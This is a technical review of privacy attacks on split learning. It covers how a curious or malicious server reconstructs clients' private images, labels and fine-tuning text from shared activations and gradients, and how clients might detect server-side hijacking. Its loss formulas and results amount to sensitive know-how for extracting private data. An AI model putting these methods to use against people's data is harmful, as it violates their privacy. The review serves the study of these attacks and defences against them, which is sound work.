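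The errors come from only 50 images per dataset, in five sets of ten, so small differences between cuts mean little. They also fluctuate with depth, falling from 0.197 to 0.119 between the second and fourth cuts on Fashion-MNIST. The drop in clone accuracy is much larger and more consistent.

Erdoğan and colleagues also attacked clients that had not yet started training. The average errors were only slightly higher, at 0.097 against 0.084 on MNIST and 0.089 against 0.083 on CIFAR-10, so they warn against assuming that an untrained network protects its inputs.

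UnSplit performed poorly on larger networks when other researchers tested it. In *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, its SSIM was at most 0.171 at every cut on both CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, found its reconstructions unrecognisable at every cut they tested. They attribute this to the problem shown in the toy example, that matching the activations does not guarantee matching the input.

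### Learning from every stage of training

The server's layers go through thousands of versions during training, and the edge server has all of them. *PCAT* (Gao and Zhang, 2023) uses this sequence to build a stand-in for the client's layers.

For each batch, the client sends z and y as usual, and the server computes its update. The server then picks examples with the same labels from a small dataset of its own, runs them through the stand-in and its own layers, and uses the resulting gradients to update only the stand-in. The server's layers learn only from the client's data, and the client receives the same gradients as it would without an attack.

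Gao and Zhang showed the value of the intermediate versions of the server's layers on MNIST, with a server that had one example of each digit. A network trained on those ten examples alone reached 51.3% accuracy. A stand-in trained against the finished server layers reached 83.1%, and one that followed the layers through training reached 90.7%. Early versions of the layers are unreliable, and in another test, skipping the first hundred batches raised accuracy from 89.6% to 91.1%.

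The server doesn't need to know the client's architecture. On MNIST, a stand-in more complex than the client's layers did about as well as an exact match (97.1% against 97.2%), while a simpler one reached only 73.6%. A server that doesn't know the architecture should therefore err toward a larger network.

To recover images, the server trains a decoder on pairs of images and activations from the stand-in. It runs the client's smashed data through the decoder to get a rough picture, then adjusts the pixels until the stand-in's activations for that picture match the client's. The method can reconstruct images from classes missing from the server's own data. Gao and Zhang removed every 3 from the server's MNIST data and every deer from its CIFAR-10 data, and the server still recovered private pictures of both.

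Gao and Zhang report much better clones with their attack, PCAT, than with UnSplit. On MNIST, PCAT's clones reached 98.8% and 96.8% accuracy with one and two client layers, compared with 93.8% and 63.3% for UnSplit. The UnSplit figures match those Erdoğan and colleagues gave for depths three and six, because Gao and Zhang count a convolution, its ReLU and its pooling as one layer. The CIFAR-10 comparison is less fair because PCAT attacked a network with 93.2% accuracy, while the UnSplit figures come from one with 71%.

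PCAT also had the advantage of data that a real server would not normally have. In most of Gao and Zhang's experiments, including this comparison, the server had a few examples per class from the client's private training set. When they drew the examples from elsewhere, the stand-in was less accurate, and its accuracy fell further as the examples became less like the private data.

### Matching the activations themselves

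PCAT trains its stand-in without looking at the smashed data. FORA, the attack in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, instead trains its stand-in to produce activations that are statistically similar to the client's, ignoring the labels and the server's layers. Comparing activation statistics in this way exposed the swapped columns in the toy example.

FORA measures similarity in two ways. One is a discriminator D, a small network that learns to output a high probability for the client's activations and a low one for the stand-in's. The stand-in then adjusts its weights to raise D's output on its own activations, which means minimising

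log(1 − D(f̃(x′)))

where x′ is a batch of the server's own images. The two networks train in alternation, so D has to find new differences as the old ones disappear.

The other measure, called multi-kernel maximum mean discrepancy, compares averages. A function φ, made from several kernel functions with different weights, maps each activation into a space with many more dimensions. The stand-in minimises the distance

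‖φ(f̃(x′)) − φ(z)‖

between the two sets of activations in that space. The distance is small when the sets have similar distributions. The server never needs the original image behind a particular z, because it compares whole groups.

When training ends, the server trains a decoder on the stand-in and applies it to the smashed data from the client's final training pass. The researchers tested this with CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, as the private data. The server had 5,000 images from CINIC-10, after the researchers removed any that overlapped with CIFAR-10, and 10,000 faces from FFHQ. Without access to the client's architecture, the server built its stand-in from VGG blocks, while the client used MobileNet, a compact classifier, or ResNet-18. The table gives SSIM scores.

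| Depth of the cut | CIFAR-10: UnSplit | PCAT | FORA | CelebA: UnSplit | PCAT | FORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.926 | 0.137 | 0.333 | 0.485 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.642 | 0.830 | 0.170 | 0.316 | 0.476 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.291 | 0.622 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.191 |
| 4 | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.030 | 0.084 | 0.092 | 0.192 |

FORA did better than PCAT almost everywhere, even though PCAT had 5% of the private CIFAR-10 images and 10% of the private CelebA images. The exception is the fourth cut on CIFAR-10, where PCAT scored higher on SSIM and PSNR, though FORA did better on LPIPS, which compares the features a trained vision network finds in the original and reconstructed images. The difference hardly matters, since both SSIM scores are far below the 0.3 that He and colleagues required for a recognisable image. On CelebA, every attack fell below that threshold at the third and fourth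 cuts.

At the second cut, the researchers also compared the stand-in's activations with the client's. On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for activations that point in the same direction, was 0.810 for FORA, 0.592 for PCAT and 0.200 for UnSplit. The ranking is the same as for the images, which supports the idea that an attack works better the more closely its stand-in behaves like the client.

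FORA's reconstructions can be much worse when the public images come from a different source than the private ones. Using CelebA's own test photographs instead of FFHQ's faces raised the SSIM at the second cut from 0.476 to 0.777. The same change made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 (0.830 against 0.832). The researchers suggest that face collections differ in how people select and align the photographs, while CIFAR-10's ten kinds of object already vary so much that the source matters less. Using a fifth as many public images, equal to 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, lowered the quality only slightly. Leaving out all animals or all vehicles reduced the SSIM on CIFAR-10 to 0.768 and 0.732, respectively.

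### Using both constraints at once

The SDAR attack uses labels and activations together. Zhu and colleagues presented it at the NDSS security conference in 2025 and later published a corrected version. They started with a simple attack, close to PCAT, that trains a stand-in for the client against the server's layers and a decoder on the stand-in's activations. Both seemed to work, as the stand-in reached a training loss similar to the real client's and the decoder accurately reconstructed the server's own images. But on the client's smashed data, the decoder's error never stabilized.

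Zhu and colleagues trace the failure to overfitting. The stand-in learns only from the server's images and can fit their labels without computing what the client's layers compute. The decoder then learns to invert a function different from the client's.

SDAR corrects this with two discriminators, both of which use binary cross-entropy (BCE). For a probability p, BCE(p, 1) = −log p and BCE(p, 0) = −log(1 − p), so the loss is small when p is close to the second argument. Here x′ and y′ are the server's images and labels, and r is the decoder.

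The discriminator d₁ learns to separate the client's activations from the stand-in's by minimising

BCE(d₁(f̃(x′)), 0) + BCE(d₁(z), 1)

The stand-in minimises

Loss(g(f̃(x′); v), y′) + λ₁ BCE(d₁(f̃(x′)), 1)

The first term rewards activations that g classifies correctly, as in PCAT. The second rewards activations that d₁ mistakes for the client's.

The discriminator d₂ works on pictures. It learns to separate the server's real images from the decoder's reconstructions of private ones by minimising

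BCE(d₂(r(z)), 0) + BCE(d₂(x′), 1)

The decoder minimises

MSE(x′, r(f̃(x′))) + λ₂ BCE(d₂(r(z)), 1)

The first term trains the decoder on images whose reconstructions the server can check. The second pushes the decoder's reconstructions of private images, which the server cannot check, to look like real photographs. In the basic protocol, the server also feeds the labels to the decoder and both discriminators. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the second terms. All of these networks train alongside the real task, and g is updated only on the client's data.

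Zhu and colleagues tested SDAR on ResNet-20, a standard 20-layer classifier for small images. The split level is the number of its nine blocks that run on the client. At level 7, the client runs 15 layers and the server runs 5. The table gives the mean squared error on CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Split level | PCAT, architecture known | SDAR, architecture known | SDAR, architecture unknown |
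|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0237 | 0.0084 | 0.0103 |
| 5 | 0.0337 | 0.0118 | 0.0143 |
| 6 | 0.0382 | 0.0140 | 0.0165 |
| 7 | 0.0568 | 0.0212 | 0.0258 |

SDAR's error at level 7 is below 0.025 when the server knows the architecture and just above 0.025 when it doesn't. An error of 0.0212 corresponds to a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 16.7 decibels, so the copy is far from perfect, although Zhu and colleagues report that the pictures still look good. PCAT's error of 0.0568 is only slightly lower than that of a plain grey square.

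They also removed parts of the attack one at a time at level 7. The error was 0.0607 without either discriminator, 0.0579 with d₂ alone, 0.0234 with d₁ alone, and 0.0212 with both. Withholding the labels from the decoder and discriminators raised the error only from 0.0212 to 0.0229. So almost all of the improvement comes from making the stand-in's activations resemble the client's, which FORA also does.

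The extra work is small. On half of a data-centre graphics processor, a training step at level 7 took 0.174 seconds with SDAR and 0.132 seconds with PCAT. With UnSplit, which solves a new search problem for every batch, it took 6,930 seconds, or almost two hours.

### Depth, width and several clients

Deeper cuts made reconstruction harder in all of these studies, but depth alone did not stop SDAR. Zhu and colleagues moved the cut to level 9, where the client runs every convolutional layer and the server has only 650 weights. The attack's error was still falling when training ended. A cut this deep removes most of the purpose of split learning, because the client does nearly all the computing.

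Width may explain why, since Zhu and colleagues doubled and halved the number of filters in every layer and found that wider networks, which send more numbers for each image, leaked more. At levels 7 to 9, the standard ResNet-20 sends 4,096 numbers for an image that contains 3,072. Doubling the filters raises this to 8,192, and halving them lowers it to 2,048, fewer than the image contains. Many earlier experiments used wide networks and shallow cuts. Gao and Zhang, for example, attacked a network with up to 512 filters in a layer. Such tests make an attack look stronger than it would be against a narrower network.

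SDAR also needs less data than its default set-up uses. Shrinking the server's dataset from the size of the client's to 5% of that size raised the error at level 7 from 0.0212 to 0.0297. On CIFAR-100, removing 10 of the 100 classes from the server's data raised the level 7 error from 0.0220 to 0.0329.

Most of these experiments have a single client. Erdoğan and colleagues argue that the number of clients makes no difference, since each client continues from the previous one's weights and the server receives one continuous sequence. That argument fits the relay form of split learning, but in split federated learning the clients' sub-models differ between averagings, so one stand-in has to imitate several slightly different functions.

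Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing this. They divided the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, among several clients that took turns. SDAR's error at level 7 rose from 0.0300 with one client to 0.0383 with two and 0.0419 with ten. They point out that the server knows which client sent each batch and could collect suitable images for each client. In split federated learning, the server could also keep a separate stand-in for each client and reset them all to a common version after each averaging step, though none of these studies tried this.

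### Labels in the U-shaped split

When the client keeps the last layers and the labels, the server has to imitate two parts of the network. SDAR adds a second stand-in, h̃, for the client's last layers, and trains it together with f̃ on the server's labelled images. The server then guesses a private label by computing

ŷ = h̃(g(z; v))

Without a further change, h̃ memorises the server's own examples and the attack fails. In the worst case, h̃'s accuracy on private labels dropped to nearly zero. Zhu and colleagues therefore replace each of the server's labels with a random one, with a fixed probability. This noise makes memorising harder and forces h̃ to rely on patterns that also hold for the client's data. With this change, SDAR correctly guessed about 98% of the private CIFAR-10 labels at every split level, while PCAT's guesses were no better than chance at level 7. SDAR's image error at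 level 7 remained below 0.025.

In this test, the client kept only an averaging step and one fully connected layer at the end of the network. The middle layers, on the server, had already learned to separate the classes, so the server only had to work out which group was which class. A client that kept more layers at the end would leave the server with less information about the classes.

UnSplit's label attack picks the label whose gradient best matches the one the server received. It recovered every label, but only when the client's last part was a single layer and the gradient came from a single example. When Gao and Zhang added a second layer, its accuracy fell to 9.1% on MNIST and 8.1% on CIFAR-10, about the same as guessing. PCAT reached 96.6% and 92.6% in the same comparison.

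### What the attacks assume

| Attack | Knowledge of the client's layers | Data the server needs | How realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-free attack (2019) | Structure helps a great deal | Labelled images from the same distribution | Plausible for common kinds of image, but attacks a finished network |
| UnSplit | Structure required | None | Realistic, but works only on small networks and early cuts |
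| PCAT | None | A few labelled examples, usually from the private set | Weak, because the server should not have private examples |
| FORA | None | Unlabelled images of the same kind | The most realistic, if a suitable public collection exists |
| SDAR | None, but structure helps slightly | Labelled images from the same distribution | Plausible, but the tests give the server unusually well-matched data |

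It is reasonable to assume that the server knows the structure of the clients' sub-models. Zhu and colleagues note that the parties have to agree on a network and a cut before they start. Erdoğan and colleagues give the example of a researcher who designs the model and runs the server while hospitals act as clients. In some split federated systems, the edge server also chooses the starting weights, so it would have an exact copy of every client's sub-model for the first batch of training. UnSplit, PCAT and SDAR don't use those weights and start from random ones instead.

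The assumption that the server holds private examples is hard to defend. A colluding client could supply some, but it could also hand over its sub-model, and the server would then not need a substitute for it.

SDAR's data assumption falls between these. Its private and auxiliary images are separate parts of the same dataset, so they have the same sources, cropping and mix of classes. Public images will rarely match that well, and the CelebA results for FORA show how much a mismatch can degrade the reconstructions. SDAR also cannot use images from classes outside the client's task, which rules out CIFAR-100 for attacking CIFAR-10. The server would have to find labelled examples of the right classes, which is easy for cats and cars but much harder for a rare disease.

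All of these attacks assume knowledge of either the network or the data. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether an attack could work with neither, though they expect it to be very difficult. The toy layer suggests why, since a server with neither kind of knowledge cannot tell the true input from the alternatives.

Recent work on defences assumes this knowledge by default. *CausShield* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies vertical federated learning, in which several parties hold different parts of the same records and each sends activations to a server. The honest-but-curious server has the labels, knows the architecture of the other parties' layers, and can also hold a labelled dataset with a similar distribution. Without a defence, the reconstruction error on CIFAR-10 was 0.017, slightly lower than SDAR's at level 7, though the networks and the division of the data differ. Jiang and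 colleagues name SDAR as one of the two strongest recent attacks. The other, URVFL, steers the client's layers during training, so it is not passive.

When clients fine-tune a public network on their own data instead of training one from scratch, the server has less to guess because it can start from the same public weights. Wang, Zhu and Li (2025) nevertheless called it an open question whether model inversion works in split fine-tuning.

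## What can a server recover by tampering with training, and can clients notice?

A malicious server can use the gradients it returns to choose the function the client's layers learn, while a passive server has to work with whatever function they learn.

The toy layer shows how much control this gives the server. For the input (3, 1), the client sends (3, 4, 2). Suppose the server replies with the gradient (0, 1, 0) and the client's step size is 0.1. The client subtracts 0.1 × (3, 1) from its second row, (1, 1), which becomes (0.7, 0.9), and the same input now gives 3 in the second position instead of 4. For a single linear layer, an update with gradient g changes the activations for that input from z to

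z − η‖x‖² g

The server therefore chooses the direction of the change without knowing x. It still can't set a target for each image, because it doesn't know which image produced which activations. The feature-space hijacking attack of Pasquini and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing groups of activations.

### Steering the client towards an invertible function

In this attack, the server drops the agreed task and trains three networks of its own. It needs auxiliary images of the same general kind as the clients', such as faces, but no labels. It doesn't need to know the design of the clients' layers or what the clients want the network to learn.

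The encoder e turns an image into activations of the same shape as the smashed data, and the decoder r turns them back into an image. For a batch x′ of its own images, the server adjusts both to minimise

MSE(r(e(x′)), x′)

The discriminator D takes a set of activations and estimates the probability that they came from the encoder. With z for the client's smashed data, it learns by minimising

log(1 − D(e(x′))) + log D(z)

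This loss is low when D gives the encoder's activations a high probability and the client's a low one. The server then computes a loss for the client,

log(1 − D(z))

and returns its gradient with respect to z in place of the real ∂L/∂z. By following the protocol, the client changes its layers until D mistakes their activations for the encoder's. FORA uses the same kind of loss in the opposite direction, moving the server's stand-in towards the client's activations.

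Once the two sets of activations overlap, the server applies the decoder r to the activations z that the client sends, and r(z) approximates the private image. The server trains all three networks while the client trains, so it only has to collect images beforehand.

These losses do not strictly guarantee that the client's layers map each private image to its own code, because the layers could, in principle, produce activations with the right overall distribution but match them to the wrong images. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that the method matches the two spaces of activations without forcing the client's layers to compute the same function as the encoder. They kept the encoder shallow, to give the client a smooth target, and made the discriminator deeper than the other networks. The evidence that the images do match up is experimental.

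### What the hijacked layers reveal

Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CelebA and Omniglot, which contains 1,623 handwritten characters with only a few examples of each. The client ran an initial convolution followed by one to four residual blocks, which are pairs of convolutions with a shortcut around them. The attack reconstructed images accurately within about 1,000 iterations on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 2,000 on Omniglot and 3,000 on CelebA. Each iteration processes one batch, so with 64 images per batch, 1,000 iterations is roughly one pass through MNIST.

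A deeper cut slowed the attack but hardly changed the final error, perhaps partly because the network was wide. At the deepest cut, the client sent 16,384 numbers for a CelebA image that contains 12,288, so the activations were large enough to hold the whole image.

The attack also worked with poorly matched auxiliary images. Pasquini and colleagues reconstructed CelebA images using UTKFace as the auxiliary set, which covers ages from 0 to 116 and a wider range of ethnicities, and the error barely rose. When they swapped the datasets, the server reconstructed infants and greyscale pictures, neither of which appears in CelebA. FORA's reconstructions lost much more quality when its auxiliary faces came from a different collection, though the two experiments used different networks and measures.

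A harder test used STL-10, which has ten classes, to attack Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. About 95% of the private classes were missing from the server's data. The reconstructions had altered colours and missing details but still showed the private pictures. In another test, 900 photographs of skin lesions were enough to attack a separate collection of 10,015.

Pasquini and colleagues also removed one digit at a time from the server's MNIST images. After 15,000 iterations, the error for the missing digit was usually only slightly higher than for the others. The gap was larger for zero, perhaps because its shape is hard to build from the other digits, but the reconstructed zeros were still accurate.

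A server that wants only one fact about each record can replace the decoder with a small classifier, trained on its own labelled images. The encoder then learns activations that make the chosen attribute easy to read, and the client's layers learn to imitate them. On CelebA and UTKFace, the server inferred whether a face was a man's or a woman's with over 90% accuracy, in fewer iterations than a full reconstruction needed. On a set of photographs of 40 people, it identified every person correctly. Identifying people this way requires labelled photographs of the same people, so a server could recognise known individuals in the private data but not identify strangers.

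### Why the attack carries over to split federated learning

Pasquini and colleagues argue that the attack applies equally to split federated learning, because the edge server still controls how the client sub-models learn. Split federated learning changes only how clients update and synchronise those sub-models. They add that the attack might work better there, since many clients send smashed data at once and the discriminator gets larger batches.

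They did not test this, but the argument is sound based on how the protocol works. Every client receives gradients from the same discriminator, so all the sub-models move towards the same target, and averaging should not undo the change. The server also knows which client sent each batch, so it can attribute every reconstructed record to its owner.

The attack uses nothing that the fed server holds, so giving aggregation to a separate party does not prevent it. Some designs still cite the attack as a reason for separate servers.

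A U-shaped split doesn't prevent this tampering either. The server can send made-up activations to the client's last layers, ignore the gradient that comes back, and keep sending its own gradient to the first layers.

Adding noise during training slows the feature-space hijacking attack but does not stop it. In *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning*, Gawron and Stubbings (2022) tested the attack on a client that trained with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one example by adding random noise. The server still reconstructed private data with low error at every noise level they tested. The attack also worked against distance-correlation training, which discourages activations that depend closely on the input.

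### Why a client can't simply test the network

In federated learning, each client has the whole network and can check its accuracy on the agreed task. A split learning client has only a few layers, so it relies on the server to report the loss and decide when training ends. A malicious server could train a separate network on the agreed task and use it to produce convincing results.

A client cannot detect hijacking by training a small classifier on its own smashed data and checking for low accuracy, because activations that let the server rebuild an image must also contain enough information to classify it. The check also fails when the server trains on random labels, which *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) tested. The classifier reached 92.1% accuracy on MNIST after honest training and 91.5% after random-label training. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 28.3% and 28.9%.

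### Inserting wrong labels

SplitGuard instead relies on the hijacking loss containing no labels. The client occasionally sends a batch with deliberately wrong labels. An honest server returns gradients that push the client's layers away from what they have learned, so these gradients differ from the usual ones in size and direction. A hijacking server's gradients don't depend on the labels, so wrong labels don't change them.

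The client keeps the gradients from wrongly labelled batches in a set F and divides the others at random into R₁ and R₂, which together form R. Write θ(A, B) for the angle between the sums of the gradients in two sets, and d(A, B) for the difference between their average lengths. The client computes

S = [θ(F, R)·d(F, R) − θ(R₁, R₂)·d(R₁, R₂)] / [d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂) + ε]

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first product measures how unusual the wrongly labelled batches look, and the second measures how much ordinary batches differ from each other by chance. The client converts S into a score between 0 and 1, and a low score suggests an attack. To protect its own layers, the client discards the updates from wrongly labelled batches.

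Erdoğan and colleagues compared several rules for deciding when a score is too low, all with a threshold of 0.9. The quickest uses only the latest score, two others average the last 10 or 20 scores, and the slowest takes a majority vote over groups of five. They tested each rule on 100 hijacked and 100 honest training runs, all limited to the first epoch. Every rule detected every attack. The table shows how often each rule wrongly flagged an honest server, and how much of the epoch had passed on average when it detected an attack.

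| Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Epoch completed at detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest score | 1% | 9% | 20% | 90% | 2–12% |
| Average of 10 | 0% | 3% | 29% | 75% | 14–20% |
| Average of 20 | 0% | 1% | 21% | 45% | 24–33% |
| Majority vote | 0% | 0% | 2% | 11% | 55–70% |

False alarms are most common on the harder tasks. A network that has learned little gets most labels wrong, so random labels barely change its gradients and honest training looks suspicious. The 90% false-alarm rate on CIFAR-100 makes the quickest rule useless there. Even a low rate adds up across clients. With 20 clients, a 2% false-alarm rate and independent errors, an honest run would trigger at least one alarm about a third of the time.

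Waiting longer reduces false alarms but gives the attacker more time. When the client used the quickest rule, the attacker obtained little more than random noise. Under the majority vote, reconstructions from the CIFAR datasets still lacked the distinguishing features of the originals, but those from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were more accurate. On MNIST, the vote came after about 520 batches, roughly half as many as Pasquini and colleagues needed for accurate reconstructions.

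SplitGuard caused no consistent drop in accuracy after three epochs, and it lengthened an epoch on CIFAR-10 from 19.7 to 24.2 seconds. But clients must insert bad data into the shared training. Fu, Ma and colleagues found in *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (NDSS 2023) that a server can evade such a check, and *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) still lists this as a known weakness.

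### Comparing gradients that share a label

Fu and colleagues proposed a check that inserts nothing, which they call Gradients Scrutinizer. It also relies on the missing labels. Let s be the discriminator's output before the final function σ that converts it into a probability. The hijacking loss is log(1 − σ(s)), and its gradient is

∂L/∂s = −σ(s)

The tampering server's loss does not use labels, while an honest classifier's does. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the output for each class is the predicted probability, minus 1 if that class is the correct one. If an untrained network gives three classes a probability of 1/3 each, two pictures of cats produce the same gradient, (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3), while a dog produces (1/3, −2/3, 1/3). The cosine similarity is 1 between the cats and −0.5 between a cat and the dog. Other layers blur this contrast before the gradients reach the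 client, but Fu and colleagues could still measure it there.

The client compares every pair of gradients in a batch and combines three measures into one score:

- the gap between the average similarity of same-label pairs and that of different-label pairs, which is larger in honest training
- how smoothly the two averages change over time, since training against a discriminator is less stable
- how much the two ranges of similarity overlap

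The score's parameters were set on Fashion-MNIST and reused on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet. The client started checking at step 50, decided after ten scores, and detected the attack at step 59 on all four datasets. The table compares the SSIM of the reconstructions at that step with the SSIM the attack reaches if nobody stops it.

| Private images | SSIM at detection | SSIM without detection |
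|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.020 | 0.752 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.086 | 0.701 |
| CelebA | 0.064 | 0.663 |
| ImageNet | 0.062 | 0.451 |

All the scores at detection are far below 0.3, the threshold for a recognisable image. But a client that stops training cannot take back the data it has already sent. By step 59, the server holds smashed data for nearly 3,800 examples and could still try a passive attack on it.

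Fu and colleagues also tested split federated learning, with 100 clients that trained for ten steps between averagings. On CIFAR-10, the check worked about as well as in ordinary split learning. It worked less well with small batches, which contain few pairs to compare. With ten equally common classes, a batch of 64 has about 200 same-label pairs and a batch of 16 has about 12. They judged the check still effective at 16, but they plot scores over time and give no false-alarm rates, so it is harder to assess how often it would falsely accuse honest servers than it is for SplitGuard.

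They also tried four modified attacks that bring labels into the gradients, and the check caught all of them. Even with no detection in place, the modified attacks reconstructed CIFAR-10 images less accurately than the original attack, with SSIMs between 0.43 and 0.68 compared with 0.70.

### Learning what honest gradients look like

Both checks require several hand-set parameters. *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard method for finding outliers instead. Before training begins, the client trains a copy of the entire network on 1% of its data, which takes only nine batches on MNIST, and saves the gradients as examples of honest ones. During training, it compares each gradient from the server with these examples.

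The method, called the local outlier factor, estimates how closely packed the points around a gradient are:

LOF = (average density around its nearest neighbours) / (density around the gradient itself)

A value near 1 means the gradient is close to similar ones, and a higher value marks it as an outlier. The client stops if most of the last ten gradients are outliers. Distances usually become less informative when points have thousands of coordinates, but Erdoğan and colleagues found that honest gradients formed a tight cluster while hijacking gradients were widely scattered.

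SplitOut detected the attack in all 100 runs on each dataset, just over 1% of the way through the first epoch, almost as soon as the client had ten gradients to judge. It wrongly flagged an honest server in 2% of runs on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, but never on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The false alarms disappeared when the client used more of its data for preparation. When a server averaged honest and hijacking gradients, SplitOut still caught at least 98% of the attacks.

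However, the client has to briefly run the whole network, which is the work split learning was meant to spare it. That is reasonable for a hospital but less so for a phone. A client that doesn't know the server's layers can use a substitute architecture, but on the CIFAR datasets it then needed more than half of its data to keep false alarms low.

SplitOut also assumes that the attack starts at the beginning of training. Honest gradients change as a network learns, so those from a later epoch may look like outliers compared with those from the first. Erdoğan and colleagues note that the earlier checks have the same limitation, and that all three have been tested only against attacks that align the client's activations with a model the server chooses.

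### Why researchers turned to passive attacks

None of these checks can detect a server that sends honest gradients. Zhu and colleagues study passive attacks partly for this reason, since clients can easily recognise hijacking as a breach of the protocol. On CIFAR-10 at split level 7, the hijacking attack's reconstructions looked only slightly better than SDAR's.

The real task also trained much faster under SDAR. A hijacking server ruins the model that everyone agreed to build, so the clients may eventually notice that it doesn't work, and the server can't use it either. A passive server gets the pictures and still has a working model.

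Hijacking needs less knowledge than SDAR because it works without labelled images. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) also notes that active attacks leak more but are easier to detect. Recent defences tend to be designed for passive attacks. *LightSplit*, for example, assumes an honest-but-curious server and singles out SDAR as the attack that shows how much such a server can recover.

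## Can text be recovered when language models are fine-tuned this way?

The attacks described so far reconstruct images, mostly from networks that clients train from scratch. Clients that train a language model usually start from a published one and fine-tune it on their own text. A curious server can download the same starting weights, which helps it recover the text. The server also has the fixed list of words that the text is drawn from, so it can test each word in turn.

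### How clients and server divide a language model

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The embedding layer replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding. A series of transformer blocks then updates these lists, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The lists a block outputs are its hidden states, one for each token. The final layers turn each hidden state into a probability for every token that could come next.

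Fine-tuning continues the training of a language model on a smaller, specialised collection of text. Yao and Li report in *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?* that fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 takes 28 GB of memory, more than most client devices have. Many systems therefore use LoRA, which keeps each large weight matrix W fixed, adds the product of two thin matrices to it, giving W + PQ, and trains only P and Q. A client that runs the embedding layer and first block of GPT-2, an older and smaller model, holds 46.5 million weights but with LoRA trains only about 25,000 added ones.

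When a language model is fine-tuned, the labels are the input text shifted by one place. For "the scan was clear", the model learns to predict "scan" after "the" and "was" after "the scan", so a client that sends its labels is also sending its text. Designers therefore prefer the U-shaped split, in which the client also keeps the last layers, although *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* notes that this doubles the traffic.

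*Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the arrangement with a 32-block Llama 2 model. The client holds the embedding layer, the first two and last two blocks, and the output layer, while the server holds the 28 blocks in between. The smashed data are the hidden states of the second block.

### Testing tokens one at a time

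Suppose the toy layer from the earlier sections has a vocabulary of three tokens, with embeddings (1, 0) for "the", (3, 1) for "scan" and (2, 5) for "clear". If the client sends (3, 4, 2), its token must be "scan", because "the" would produce (1, 1, 0) and "clear" would produce (2, 7, 10).

A fixed vocabulary also lets the server correct errors. In the earlier example, the client had updated its weights and sent (0.9, 7, 11.1) for the input (2, 5), and a server with the old weights got a best fit of about (1.1, 5.6). In an image, those would be two wrong pixel values, but for text the server picks the nearest embedding, (2, 5), and recovers "clear" exactly.

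With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, far too many to try. But in models such as GPT-2 and Llama, the hidden state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. The server can therefore identify the tokens one at a time, in order, which takes at most 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 trials.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this search almost always has only one answer. Two different texts can produce the same hidden state only if the weights take exceptional values, which random initialisation and ordinary gradient descent avoid with probability one. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of texts in six models and found no pair with the same final hidden state.

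The SIPIT algorithm uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On the smallest GPT-2, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in 28 seconds on average, while trying tokens in random order took 3,890 seconds. It also recovered every ten-token prompt from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token. SIPIT needs the model's weights and the hidden state at every position, which a split learning client sends anyway.

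Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a different search on GPT-2's last layer, which adjusts an embedding freely and chooses a token only at the end. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with more steps and a longer list of candidate tokens. Most errors involved common function words, while content words were recovered almost perfectly. SIPIT recovered all of the same 100 prompts and ran 27 to 47 times faster, so the errors came from the search and not from information missing in the hidden states.

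The attacker can also check the recovered text without seeing the original by running it through the model and comparing the hidden states with those it received. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for texts with a wrong token than for correct texts.

### Longer texts and deeper cuts

The prompts in these tests had at most 20 tokens, except in timing tests of SIPIT, which used up to 200. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) attacked longer texts by optimising the embeddings at all positions together. Their first method, embedding recovery, adjusts the embeddings directly and then picks the nearest tokens. In deep layers its gradients become very large and the search fails, so a second method, token basis selection, represents each embedding as a weighted sum of fixed directions and adjusts only the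 weights.

The table gives results for 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens on a Llama 2 model with 32 layers. The F1 score measures how many tokens the original and recovered texts share, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Layer attacked | Method | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Embedding recovery | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | Embedding recovery | 6.1% | 87.9 |
| 8 | Token basis selection | 48.2% | 82.6 |
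| 16 | Token basis selection | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | Token basis selection | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | Token basis selection | 4.0% | 56.0 |

The second method recovered a 4,112-token medical query from the middle layer of Llama 3 with an F1 of 86.9. Its reconstructions of the long prompts all contained errors, but a reader can understand a description of symptoms even if some tokens are wrong.

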